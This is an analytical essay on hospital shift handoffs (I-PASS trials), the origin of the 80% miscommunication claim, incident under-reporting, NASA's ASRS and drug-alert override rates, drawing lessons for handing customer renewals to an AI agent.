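The best-known attempt to fix hospital handoffs is I-PASS. According to Boston Children's Hospital's *I-PASS this patient to you*, paediatricians Amy Starmer and Christopher Landrigan created it after noticing that hospitals trained junior doctors rigorously to take a patient's history but gave them almost no structure for shift changes. The name is a mnemonic for five elements, which the table applies to an invented six-year-old patient with asthma.

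| Element | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How worried the next doctor should be | She is the sickest patient on the ward tonight |
| Patient summary | The story so far | She arrived this morning with an asthma attack and needs inhaled medicine every two hours |
| Action list | Tasks for the shift | Examine her at ten o'clock |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | What might happen, and what to do then | If she needs the medicine more often, call intensive care |
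| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor's restatement, with a chance to correct it | She is the first priority, with an examination at ten and a call to intensive care if two hours is too long between doses |

The third and fourth elements are the two kinds of information the Chicago interns communicated best. The contingency plan is especially useful because the sender has to turn knowledge into an instruction. "She got worse quickly last time" becomes "if she needs the medicine more often, call intensive care", which the receiver can follow without drawing any conclusion. Converted items would not necessarily get across 69% of the time, since some facts don't convert easily.

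The restatement deals with overestimation most directly, because it shows the sender what the receiver has understood. If the incoming doctor's version leaves out the call to intensive care, the outgoing doctor can add it before going home. The receiver has to put the message into their own words and say what they will do, because repeating "keep an eye on his breathing" shows only that they heard it. A restatement also can't recover something the sender never mentioned, unless hearing the case described back jogs the sender's memory.

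Hospitals usually introduce the mnemonic along with communication training, senior doctors who observe handoffs and give feedback, and a publicity campaign to keep staff using it. Hospitals in Argentina used a ten-part version that included a two-hour workshop, an hour of role-play, and posters and stickers with the I-PASS logo.

### Results from nine hospitals, then 32

Starmer, Landrigan and colleagues tested the package on junior doctors at nine children's hospitals. Their study, *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), covered 10,740 admissions. The researchers looked for errors instead of waiting for staff to report them, and used printed documents and audio recordings to assess the handoffs.

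After nine hospitals introduced a handoff programme, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, meaning errors that harmed a patient, fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Handoffs took about the same time, 2.4 minutes per patient before the programme and 2.5 after. But three of the nine hospitals had no significant reduction in errors.

Most hospitals never get the money and attention that a clinical trial brings, so the team then tried a cheaper version. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) covers 32 hospitals between 2015 and 2017, including 12 community hospitals and many adult wards. Each hospital paid for its own staff, apart from $500 incentives for reaching milestones. Experienced outside doctors coached the local leaders in monthly calls and made a one-day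 visit. The program involved 2,735 junior doctors and 760 senior "champions" who observed handoffs and gave feedback.

Before the programme, 20% of spoken handoffs and 10% of written ones contained all five elements. By 7 to 12 months after the launch, 66% of spoken handoffs and 74% of written ones did. Receivers gave a very good or excellent restatement in 83% of observed sessions, up from 31%. Major and minor harms that junior doctors blamed on a bad handoff each fell by 47%.

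After months of coaching, about a third of spoken handoffs and a quarter of written ones still lacked at least one element. These are probably underestimates. Each observed session usually covered several patients. It counted as complete if the doctors "usually or always" included each element, so a session could be scored complete even if one patient's contingency plan was missing. The doctors also knew that a senior colleague was scoring them. Omission rates this high don't require much carelessness about any single element. If omissions were independent, a doctor who remembered each element 92% of the time would include all five only 66% of the time.

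Hospitals that rely on a template alone may do worse. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston piloted the I-PASS handoff tool in 2014 and built it into its electronic records, but staff followed it only 41.6% of the time in 2018, according to *MD Anderson flips script on handoff communication* in Becker's Hospital Review. The hospital then ran a campaign to get more people to use the tool.

### Did better handoffs reduce harm?

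In both I-PASS studies, the researchers compared the same hospitals before and after the programme. Neither study had a comparison group of hospitals without the programme over the same months, and The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, noted that the nine-hospital study therefore could not establish cause and effect. Hospitals run many safety projects at once, and any of them could have reduced errors during that time.

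In the nine-hospital study, the rate of adverse events that nobody could have prevented barely changed, going from 3.0 to 2.8 per 100 admissions. This counts in the study's favour, because if the reviewers had become less thorough, both preventable and unpreventable harm should have fallen. Another safety project could still explain the result, since it would also have prevented only preventable harm.

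The evidence on harm from the 32 hospitals is weaker. It comes from surveys in which junior doctors counted the patients who had recently come to harm because of a problematic handoff, and 58.6% of the surveys came back. The respondents had just gone through a programme that told them their handoffs were improving, and Chang and colleagues had already found that doctors are poor judges of their handoffs. There were also few major events. Only 245 of the surveys came from before the programme, each covering two to four weeks of work, so the starting rate of 1.7 major events per doctor per year is based on roughly 16 to 32 reported events.

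The choice of hospitals matters too, because the team selected 32 of 80 applicants partly for the strength of their local teams and the support of their management. Several of the researchers, including Starmer and Landrigan, own shares in a company that sells I-PASS training. Starmer and colleagues point out that they designed the study before the company existed and that statisticians with no stake in it analysed the data. That partly addresses the worry about bias, but the same researchers still chose what to measure.

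Two trials with simultaneous comparison groups found no reduction in harm. Jorro-Barón, Suarez-Anzorena and colleagues (2020), in *Implementing a program to improve handoffs and reduce adverse events*, introduced a Spanish version of I-PASS in six children's intensive care units in Argentina. All six began without it, and a computer randomly chose when each would start. For several months some units had the programme and others did not, so the researchers could separate its effect from general changes over time.

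The handoffs changed enormously. Receivers had restated what they heard in 1.3% of cases before the programme and did so in 87.6% afterwards. Yet the rate of preventable harm was 60.4 events per 1,000 patient-days both with the programme and without it. Doctors did not notice an improvement either. Before the programme, 42% agreed that important information often gets lost during shift changes, and afterwards 45% did. (This is a gloomier view than the Chicago interns took, perhaps because it is easier to see poor communication in a unit as a whole than in one's own handoffs.)

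The Argentine result is weaker evidence against I-PASS than it looks. It is statistically compatible with anything from a 26% fall in preventable harm to a 34% rise. That range narrowly excludes the 30% fall at the nine hospitals, but a fall of 15% or 20% is well within it. The researchers designed the trial to detect a drop of more than half. About a third of the preventable harm was infections caught in hospital, and better handoffs at shift change would probably prevent few of those. Intensive care staff also watch their patients closely, so they may notice missing information before it causes harm.

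*Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward* (Tam, Nijjar and colleagues, 2018) reports the other trial, at a Vancouver hospital with a different mnemonic and only 45 minutes of training. The researchers drew lots to assign nine medical teams to the training and nine to carry on as usual. The trained teams handed over a third more patients than the other teams. Reviewers found errors in the care of 12 patients handed over by the trained teams (4.8%) and 8 handed over by the others (4.1%), far too few to show a difference in either direction.

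The Vancouver trial is more useful for a problem that I-PASS doesn't address, which is that the sender has to predict which cases will need a handoff. One doctor covered about 100 patients overnight, so the day teams could mention only a few of them. The night doctors recorded 1,150 encounters, counting every patient they heard about, answered questions on or treated. In 677 of these, nobody had formally handed the patient over. Trained teams handed over more patients, but this did not noticeably reduce the number of such encounters (334, compared with 343 for the other teams).

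Smaller studies fit the same pattern. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that eight of nine measures of handoff quality improved over 18 months, but found no significant change in outcomes such as readmissions. Many researchers also still use the weaker design. *Implementation of a PEWS-integrated electronic SBAR handover model for pediatric inpatients* tested another structured format, again compared separate time periods, and warns against firm causal conclusions.

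Handoffs can also have benefits that partly offset the loss of information. *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications* found that patients had more complications when one anaesthetist took over from another during an operation, but the difference disappeared after the researchers accounted for factors such as other illnesses and the length and timing of the operation. The researchers suggest that a rested replacement may notice things a tired colleague would miss.

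In *I-PASS reduces harm and improves communication*, Landrigan says that effective programmes cut harmful errors by 30% to 50% in almost any setting. The two trials make "almost any setting" hard to defend, but all of these results are consistent with a real reduction of somewhat less than 30% on ordinary wards. The evidence is much better that training gets people to include more information and to restate what they hear.

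None of the studies can show how much restatement contributed, because hospitals introduced it along with other changes. It became far more common both in Argentina, where measured harm did not fall, and at the 32 hospitals, where reported harm fell by nearly half. The case for restatement therefore rests mainly on the Chicago study's finding that senders don't know what receivers have understood, and senders can learn this from a restatement.

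### Where the 80% figure comes from

The claim that 80% of serious medical errors involve miscommunication between caregivers during a handoff appears often in writing about handoffs, but the evidence for it is about as poor as the evidence for the 22.5% rate of data decay. If the claim were true, handoffs would be by far the most important thing to fix in hospitals, and perhaps in firms that use agents.

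The claim appears in a press release from the Joint Commission Center for Transforming Healthcare (2010), which calls the number an estimate and gives no study or method. A few months later the center's project leader, Klaus Nether, repeated it in *Tackling hand-off communications* (2011). He said the Joint Commission's database of sentinel events (unexpected deaths, serious injuries, or the risk of either) validated the figure because it lists communication breakdowns among the leading causes. That ranking doesn't establish the figure, because a leading cause could account for 20% of events or 80%, and many communication breakdowns don't involve handoffs.

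The number may have begun as a statistic about communication in general. *The Impact of Nursing Characteristics and the Work Environment on Perceptions* relays that communication was the primary root cause of 82% of the sentinel events reported to the commission in 2010. That figure can't be the exact source, because the press release came out that October, before the year's data were complete. A similar figure from an earlier year could be. The claim has since changed again. The anaesthesia study cites the commission for the estimate that 80% of serious errors involve a failure of communication between caregivers, without mentioning handoffs.

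The commission's other figures imply a lower number. Starmer and colleagues cite its finding that communication errors contribute to about two in three sentinel events. The Joint Commission's *Reducing Handoff Communication Failures and Inequities in Healthcare* (2024) estimates that 67% of communication errors relate to handoffs. Multiplying the two gives about 45%. This is only a rough check, since the percentages may describe different sets of incidents.

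Independent reviews report even lower figures. *Impacts of Communication Type and Quality on Patient Safety Incidents* (Keshtkar, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 46 studies. In the 42 that counted poor communication as one cause among several, it contributed to a median of 24% of incidents, with the middle half of the studies ranging from 12% to 47%. In the other four, poor communication was the only identified cause of a median of 13% of incidents. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence low or very low. Most of the studies also relied on voluntary reports, which miss unreported incidents.

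Clapper and Ching (2019), in *Debunking the myth that the majority of medical errors are attributed*, reviewed 42 articles and found that communication errors were common in only three. They concluded that most errors are errors of commission or omission, meaning somebody did the wrong thing or failed to do the right one. This probably understates the role of communication. A night doctor who skips a test because nobody mentioned it has made an error of omission, but the cause was a failed handoff. How researchers classify such cases can greatly change the percentage of errors attributed to communication.

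Around a quarter is a more defensible estimate than 80%, and it covers all poor communication, not just handoffs. The 2010 press release has more useful figures, from staff surveys at ten hospitals that volunteered for a project on handoffs. More than 37% of handoffs were defective, meaning that the receiver couldn't safely care for the patient, but senders were dissatisfied with only 21%. The two questions were different, but the gap is what you'd expect if senders overestimate how well they have communicated.

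### When the receiver is an agent

Keshtkar and colleagues would have included studies of communication with chatbots and care robots but found none, so what follows is inferred from handoffs between people.

The sender's half of the problem should be almost the same when the recipient is an agent, because the sender is still a person who knows the case too well to see what is missing from the message. It could even be worse, because an account manager, for example, may assume that an agent with access to the CRM, the contracts and the email archive already knows about the discount.

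As the receiver, an agent can keep the full text of what the sender wrote, so it is less likely than a tired intern to forget an item. It still has to work out which items matter, and a note such as "go easy on price" is no clearer to an agent than to a new colleague. In 2010 Arora told UChicago Medicine that information technology could not replace the handoff conversation, because a doctor needs the conversation to judge what to do with the information. Software at the time could only store and display notes. An agent can hold a conversation, so Arora's objection is weaker now, provided that somebody designs the handoff as a conversation and the sender takes part.

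Restatement transfers best to agents. Hospitals needed months of coaching to get a good restatement in 83% of observed sessions, but a firm can write software that prevents an agent from starting a case until it has sent a restatement. Anthropic did something similar when it forced Claudius to check prices before quoting them. Agents also don't avoid basic questions out of embarrassment or because a colleague wants to go home.

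The content of the restatement matters as much as it does for doctors. If the renewal agent replies that it will "renew the contract and go easy on price", the account manager will see nothing wrong. If it replies that it will offer twelve months at full list price and allow up to 5% off if the customer objects, the manager can compare the 5% with the promised 15%. The agent should therefore restate its plan, including any contingencies, and not just summarise what it has read.

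This takes up the sender's time. In the Argentine units, handoffs went from 6.0 to 7.3 minutes per patient. A manager with 500 accounts might stop reading the restatements long before the last one. And as in Vancouver, nobody will have thought to hand over some of the cases that cause trouble, so the agent will have nothing to restate.

An agent that works from written notes also misses the sender's hesitation. If a doctor says a patient is fine but pauses first or glances back at the chart, an attentive colleague will know to ask another question. The doctor's written note might just read "stable". Similarly, an account manager who has a vague feeling that they promised a customer something will probably still select "standard renewal" in the CRM, and the agent will receive the same entry as it would from a manager who was certain. The agent can ask every sender how sure they are, but a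 colleague in the room could notice the doubt before the sender put it into words.

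## How often do people report a problem they have noticed?

Nobody can brief a renewal agent on every customer, so a firm will probably ask account managers to flag unusual cases and let the agent treat the rest as routine. That is safe only if the managers flag most of the exceptions they know about. Hospitals also rely on staff to report problems. When US investigators compared incident reports with a separate count of harm to patients, they found that staff had reported about one event in seven. Even for the kinds of harm that staff normally report, they had reported little more than a third of events.

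### 293 cases of harm

Hospitals ask staff to file an incident report when care harms a patient or nearly does. To measure how much goes unreported, researchers need a list of harmful events from a source other than the reports. The best-known study to compare reports with such a list is *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the Office of Inspector General, the watchdog for the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). HHS oversees Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people.

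The investigators took a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008 and screened their records for warning signs, such as a new diagnosis during the stay or a return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors then reviewed 420 cases and identified 302 events in which care had harmed a patient, whether or not anyone had made a mistake. The investigators described each event to the hospital and asked whether it was in the hospital's incident reporting system. Hospitals answered for 293 events, and staff had reported 40 of them, or 14%.

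Staff were no better at reporting the worst events. They reported two of the 18 that ended in death or permanent disability. The unreported events included four deaths from bleeding after patients received blood-thinning drugs.

The true share may be somewhat higher than 14%, because the request came about two years after the events and some hospitals may have lost reports or withheld them for fear of lawsuits. The figure also covers all harm, including harm that nobody recognised at the time. For an agent, it matters more how often staff report something they would normally consider worth reporting. Hospital administrators judged that 25% of all the events were ones staff would normally report, but found no reports of them. If all 40 reported events were also of this kind, staff reported about 36% of such events. Otherwise, the share was lower.

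Staff noticed 24 of those 40 events during ordinary patient care, and found the other 16 through safety checks or routine screening of records and tests. So only 8% of the 293 events reached the system because someone noticed a problem during ordinary work and reported it. The renewal agent would depend on this kind of reporting.

Reporting was even lower in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, where healthcare professionals had reported 2% of the adverse events that reviewers found in patient records. The paper also cites a study by Sari and colleagues in which a hospital reporting system contained 5% of the harmful incidents. The studies may have defined harm differently, so the gap between 2% and 14% does not necessarily mean that some hospitals were more diligent.

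The 2% study also shows that reports and records can cover largely different problems. Reviewers found an adverse event in the records of 441 patients, and 348 patients were involved in a staff report, a patient complaint or a legal claim, but only 16 patients were in both groups. The reviewers found no adverse event for the other 332 patients with reports, although somebody had considered their situations important enough to report. A review of records is therefore a useful check on reporting, but it also misses problems.

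### Has reporting improved?

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* repeated the study for patients who left hospital in October 2018. Hospitals missed 49% of harm events, compared with 86% ten years earlier. A companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), says this suggests improvement.

The improvement is probably real, but it doesn't necessarily mean that people became more willing to speak up. The later study counted an event as captured if it appeared in any surveillance system, not just in an incident report. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals had most often flagged the captured events through reviews of medical records (54%) or real-time monitoring of patients (40%). Much of the gain could therefore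 have come from hospitals searching for harm themselves. Hospitals had definitely captured 94 of the 266 events, or 35%, and the investigators could not tell whether they had captured another 16%.

Of the 94 captured events, hospitals were legally required to report 15 to the federal government or their state, but they reported only five. In some of the unreported cases, they wrongly believed that an infection did not meet the reporting criteria.

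### Why people stay silent

According to administrators in the 2012 study, staff most often failed to report an event because they did not think it was reportable. This was the reason for 62% of all the events. Often there had been no visible mistake, or the harm was a known side effect. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample, but only one of 17 harms related to catheters, such as infections. Falls are sudden and hospitals train staff to report them, whereas catheter infections develop slowly and happen often enough to seem normal. Administrators at the 34 hospitals with a reported event said they wanted to hear about any harm, but none of those hospitals kept a list of events that staff had to report.

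An instruction to "flag anything unusual" also depends on a person's sense of what is normal. An account manager who has promised discounts for years won't regard another one as unusual. "Flag any price below the list price" is a better instruction because it avoids this problem.

But the explanations came from administrators, not from the staff who had kept quiet. Administrators may not know that their staff are afraid of them, and those who do know have little reason to tell a federal investigator. So the 62% is weak evidence that confusion matters more than fear.

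Other research suggests that fear is common. The *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* found that a culture of penalising staff for reporting was a major deterrent, and that lack of feedback and heavy workloads also discouraged reports. Outside hospitals, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. Many feared that others would think badly of them. The 85% can't be converted into a reporting rate, because it includes people who stayed quiet only once.

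A team can also appear to make few mistakes because its members are afraid to report them. Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) compared drug errors in eight hospital units and found more detected errors in the better-led ones, contrary to what Edmondson had expected. An interviewer who did not know the error counts found that staff in some units discussed mistakes openly while staff in others hid them, so Edmondson concluded that the better-led units were probably revealing more errors rather than making more. Edmondson later studied this openness as psychological safety, a shared belief that people can take risks such as admitting a mistake without suffering for it. Eight units are too few to show how much of the difference came from openness, but a firm that rewarded teams for having few reported problems could easily reward teams that hide them.

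People may also stay silent because they expect nothing to happen. In the 2012 study, five of the 40 reports contributed to a change in hospital policy or practice. In the follow-up, hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48 captured events for which there was enough information. Many investigations will rightly end without a change. But a nurse who never hears the outcome can't tell a careful decision to do nothing from an unread report. If the renewal agent ignores a flag, or acts on it without telling anyone, the account manager has the same reason to stop reporting problems.

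Finally, each person may assume that somebody else has already reported the problem. Administrators suspected that this and a lack of time were why staff failed to report familiar kinds of harm. Having more witnesses makes a report more likely only if each witness remains reasonably likely to act. Suppose a lone witness has a 50% chance of reporting a problem. If there are three witnesses and each has only a 20% chance, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. When an agent is involved, all three may assume that it already has the information.

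### Aviation's confidential reports

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) generally receives more than 10,000 safety reports a month, according to the agency's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Most come from pilots, but flight attendants, air traffic controllers and mechanics also file them.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 because one airline's warning had failed to reach another. In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance on the approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots but had no system for telling other airlines.

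Its design deals with several of the reasons for silence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and can punish pilots, pays for the system but does not receive reporters' names. NASA removes identifying details, returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroys the original. The rules in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* also protect people who report their own violations. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

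- the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot reported it to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

Besides reducing fear, this gives a pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude a selfish reason to report it, which is the kind of incentive Grudin recommended for office software. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter based on the reports and has sent more than 8,150 safety alerts to organisations that can fix problems, so people who file reports can see that someone reads them.

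Nobody randomly assigned these features to pilots, so it's unclear how much each one contributes. The FAA evidently believes that protection matters. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes an October 2026 order that exempts certain information from public records requests when industry groups share it voluntarily. The FAA thought fear of publication could discourage these groups from sharing. The order excludes reckless conduct and deliberate falsification, and does not replace ASRS.

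Reports still achieve little if nobody acts on them. Before an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, pilots had been filing confidential reports about helicopters flying too close to planes there. Good Morning America describes one from 2015 about a near collision, and another in which a captain called the airport "probably the most dangerous" in the country. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes, found in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters and had not acted on recommendations from local controllers. It also found that the Army had taken only a limited part in safety reporting.

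A firm could easily copy the protection from punishment by promising not to discipline an account manager who reports an unauthorised discount before the agent sends the offer. Confidentiality is harder to copy. NASA can tell an airport that its taxiway markings are confusing without saying who complained, but a report to the renewal agent has to name the customer who expects the discount, and that usually reveals who promised it. Confidential reports are better suited to finding general faults, such as a type of contract that the agent keeps misreading.

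### Why 10,000 reports do not give a rate

People in aviation report many problems, but we don't know whether they report most of them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) receives ten thousand reports a month, which could be half of the incidents it covers or a twentieth, because there is no independent count of those incidents.

The FAA warns that ASRS data generally shouldn't be used to infer trends or to compare how common different kinds of incident are. People differ in whether they know about the system, how motivated they are to use it and how serious they think an incident must be before they report it. NASA doesn't investigate the accuracy of most reports, and several people may report the same event. Intake has risen from about 400 reports a month in the early days to more than 10,000, but flying hasn't become 25 times as dangerous. Intake fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020,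 when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic.

Officials can interpret both rises and falls in the number of reports as good news. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'* quotes NASA's view that a surge of reports in 2023 was a positive sign. FAA's *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Drop for Second Year In a Row* (2026) treats a 14% fall in pilots' reports of people shining lasers at aircraft as evidence that "laser strikes are decreasing". Both interpretations may be right, but reports of laser strikes would also have fallen by 14% if the number of strikes had stayed the same and pilots had reported 80% of them in 2024 and 69% in 2025.

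### How much can an agent infer from silence?

If staff report a fraction *q* of exceptions, and each report describes a different, genuine exception, then *N* reports imply about *N*/*q* exceptions. Suppose a firm renews 1,000 contracts and account managers flag 12 of them. The table shows how many exceptions those 12 flags would imply at different values of *q*. The first three values come from the hospital studies, and the last is what a confident manager might assume.

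| Share of exceptions reported (*q*) | Exceptions implied by 12 flags | Share of the 988 unflagged contracts that are exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 60% |
| 14% | 86 | 7.5% |
| 36% | 33 | 2.1% |
| 90% | 13 | 0.1% |

The firm sees 12 flags in every row, so it can't tell from them whether the agent is about to mishandle one contract or several hundred. Even if the firm knew *q* exactly, it could only roughly estimate the number of exceptions, because the number of flags depends partly on chance. If *q* is 14%, 12 flags are consistent with about 45 to 140 exceptions.

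None of these rates comes from a sales team. Account managers might report problems more often than hospital staff, since a promised discount is easier to recognise than a slow infection, or less often if the discount broke a rule. The hospital figures shouldn't be used to estimate *q*, but they are a reason not to assume it is high.

If staff never flag routine contracts, the formula for stale CRM entries also gives the probability that an unflagged contract is an exception, with exceptions replacing changes and flags replacing edits. Suppose 10% of contracts are exceptions. If staff flag 14% of the exceptions (*q* = 14%), the lack of a flag lowers the probability that a contract is an exception from 10% to 8.7%, so the agent learns almost nothing. If *q* is 90%, the probability falls to 1.1%, and treating the contract as routine is much more reasonable.

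A team that reports no exceptions may still have many. If staff have a 14% chance of reporting each exception, independently of the others, a team with 20 exceptions has about a 5% chance of reporting none. The chance is much higher if staff stay silent for a shared reason, such as a manager who reacts badly to problems.

A single value of *q* can also mislead when staff report some problems much more readily than others. At the reporting rates in the 2012 study, a hospital with ten reported falls and one reported catheter harm would have had ten falls and about 17 catheter harms. Administrators worried that this skews safety spending towards falls. In the renewal example, staff might flag every customer who has changed address but almost none to whom they have made an awkward promise. An agent that learned to recognise exceptions from those flags would get better at spotting address changes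 but would learn little about promises.

To estimate *q*, somebody has to check the unflagged cases for exceptions, as the doctors did with patients' records. The firm could also require account managers to confirm that each contract is routine, so that silence no longer counts as an answer. However, people may learn to dismiss these requests as they do other automated warnings.

The firm will need to repeat the estimate once the agent is in use. Account managers who see it handle renewals well may stop mentioning odd cases because they assume it will deal with them correctly. Flags would then fall from 12 to perhaps six, and the firm might conclude that exceptions were becoming rarer when account managers were just reporting fewer of them.

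## Why do people stop responding to alerts?

A firm that can't rely on staff to report exceptions unprompted can use software to look for them and alert someone. Hospitals have long done this with prescriptions. When a doctor orders a drug, software checks the order against the patient's record and shows an alert if it finds a danger, such as a recorded allergy or another drug that interacts with it. The doctor can change the order, or override the alert and go ahead with the order. Doctors override a great many alerts, and an override may be right or wrong.

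*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviews 44 studies of drug interaction alerts and estimates from pooled results that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts. The rate ranged from 55.4% to 95.7% across individual studies, so the average is a poor guide to any one hospital. Only five studies assessed what happened to patients, so researchers know much more about how often clinicians override alerts than about how much harm this does.

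### Four days in one hospital system

*Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era* (Bryant, Fletcher and Payne, 2014) analysed four days of drug orders at a large teaching hospital system. The 461 physicians placed 18,354 orders and received 2,455 alerts, of which they overrode 2,280 (93%). The override rate did not differ significantly between senior doctors and trainees, and it was this high even though the hospitals had worked intensively to improve the software and reduce unnecessary alerts.

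Bryant and colleagues conclude that fatigue does not seem to contribute to overrides. The average physician in their study saw only 1.3 alerts a day, and physicians who saw more alerts did not override a significantly larger share of them.

That goes a little too far. The average physician saw about five alerts over four days. Accepting one of them would lower a physician's override rate from 100% to 80%, so differences between physicians are mostly noise. The overall override rate was already 93%, so the busiest physicians couldn't have overridden alerts much more often. Four days of data also can't show whether everyone had learned to dismiss alerts years earlier.

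Still, the override rate doesn't seem to simply rise with the number of alerts. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, software at two Saudi hospitals generated 87 alerts per 100 drug orders, compared with 13 per 100 in the American study. The Saudi clinicians overrode 95% of them, almost the same share as the American clinicians. One possible explanation for both results is that most of the alerts weren't worth acting on.

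### Are most overrides correct?

Doctors often override an alert because they know something that the software doesn't. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) collected the reasons that doctors gave for overrides in 23 studies. Doctors often said that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble, or that they planned to monitor the patient. Others said that the medication list was out of date, that the patient did not have the listed allergy, or that the software lacked the patient's weight.

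If those doctors were right about the records, stale or missing data caused the alerts and overriding them was correct. But an override doesn't by itself repair the record, so the next order can set off the same alert. A renewal agent would have this problem too. Suppose it warns an account manager that a customer's contact seems to have left, and the manager, who spoke to her yesterday, dismisses the warning. The manager has the fact the agent needs, but the agent receives only the dismissal. Asking for a reason helps only if people give one, and in the Saudi hospitals 37.7% of overrides had none.

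Researchers usually judge whether overrides were appropriate by having doctors or pharmacists compare them with the patient's record and published guidelines. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, between 29.4% and 100% of overrides were appropriate. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

Some of this variation comes from the type of alert. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014), one of the studies in the review by Poly and colleagues, covers 2009 to 2011. The last column of the table shows the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that reviewers thought were wrong.

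| Subject of the alert | Override rate | Appropriate share of overrides | Wrong overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5 |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% | 53 |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48 |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69 |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they wrongly overrode about eleven times as many kidney alerts. They overrode allergy alerts far more often than duplicate-drug alerts, but wrongly overrode about the same number of each. A hospital that used override rates to decide which alerts needed attention would rank allergy alerts near the top, although they belong near the bottom.

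The share of overrides judged appropriate also depends on the reviewers' standards. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, looked at interaction alerts from the same three years and found that 68% of overrides were appropriate, compared with 12% in the other study. Doctors overrode about 60% of the alerts in both studies, and five researchers worked on both. Reviewers within each study mostly agreed with one another, so the most likely explanation is that the two studies used different criteria. For example, a lenient reviewer might accept "will monitor" as a good reason, while a strict one might look for evidence that the doctor monitored the patient.

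Many overrides are correct, and for allergies the large majority seem to be. But doctors also dismiss many alerts they should have acted on, and this can hurt people. Only five of the 23 studies looked at harm from drugs, and according to Poly and colleagues, all five found that inappropriate overrides increased it.

### Why good software gives mostly false alarms

Suppose software screens 1,000 contract renewals for problems, such as a promised discount that is missing from the CRM, and ten of the contracts have a problem. The software detects 90% of the real problems and wrongly flags 10% of the other 990 contracts, so it raises nine true alerts and 99 false ones. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that point to a real problem, is 9 out of 108, or about 8%.

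If a share *p* of cases have a problem, and the software flags a share *s* of those cases and a share *f* of the rest, then the positive predictive value is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). In the table, only one number changes at a time.

| Change to the example | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| The software detects every real problem | 10 | 99 | 9% |
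| It wrongly flags 5% of the other contracts | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| It wrongly flags 1% of the other contracts | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| Only five contracts have a problem | 4.5 | 99.5 | 4% |

Better detection barely helps, because the false alerts come from the 990 contracts with nothing wrong. Cutting false alarms helps much more, but even at a 1% false alarm rate, the manager would find nothing wrong slightly more than half the time. The last row shows that if staff improve the firm's records and halve the number of real problems, each alert becomes about half as likely to be right, even though the software is as good as before.

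This is arithmetic, so it applies to any detector of rare problems, whether it checks prescriptions or contracts. It would also apply to an agent that asked permission before every step, since most steps are harmless.

In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers found that only 28 of 382 real drug alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the relevant share among all of the system's alerts was probably higher.

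*A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* describes a hospital that took the opposite approach and used a short list of rules. Its software raised 18,666 alerts on 2.7 million orders, fewer than one per 100, and doctors overrode only 15% of them. One rule, about how much fluid to mix with an injected drug, accounted for 44% of the overrides, and doctors overrode it 98% of the time. The hospital may differ from American ones in many other ways, such as how freely doctors feel they can disagree with the software. But doctors who accepted most alerts still dismissed this one almost every time, which suggests they were responding to each alert's content.

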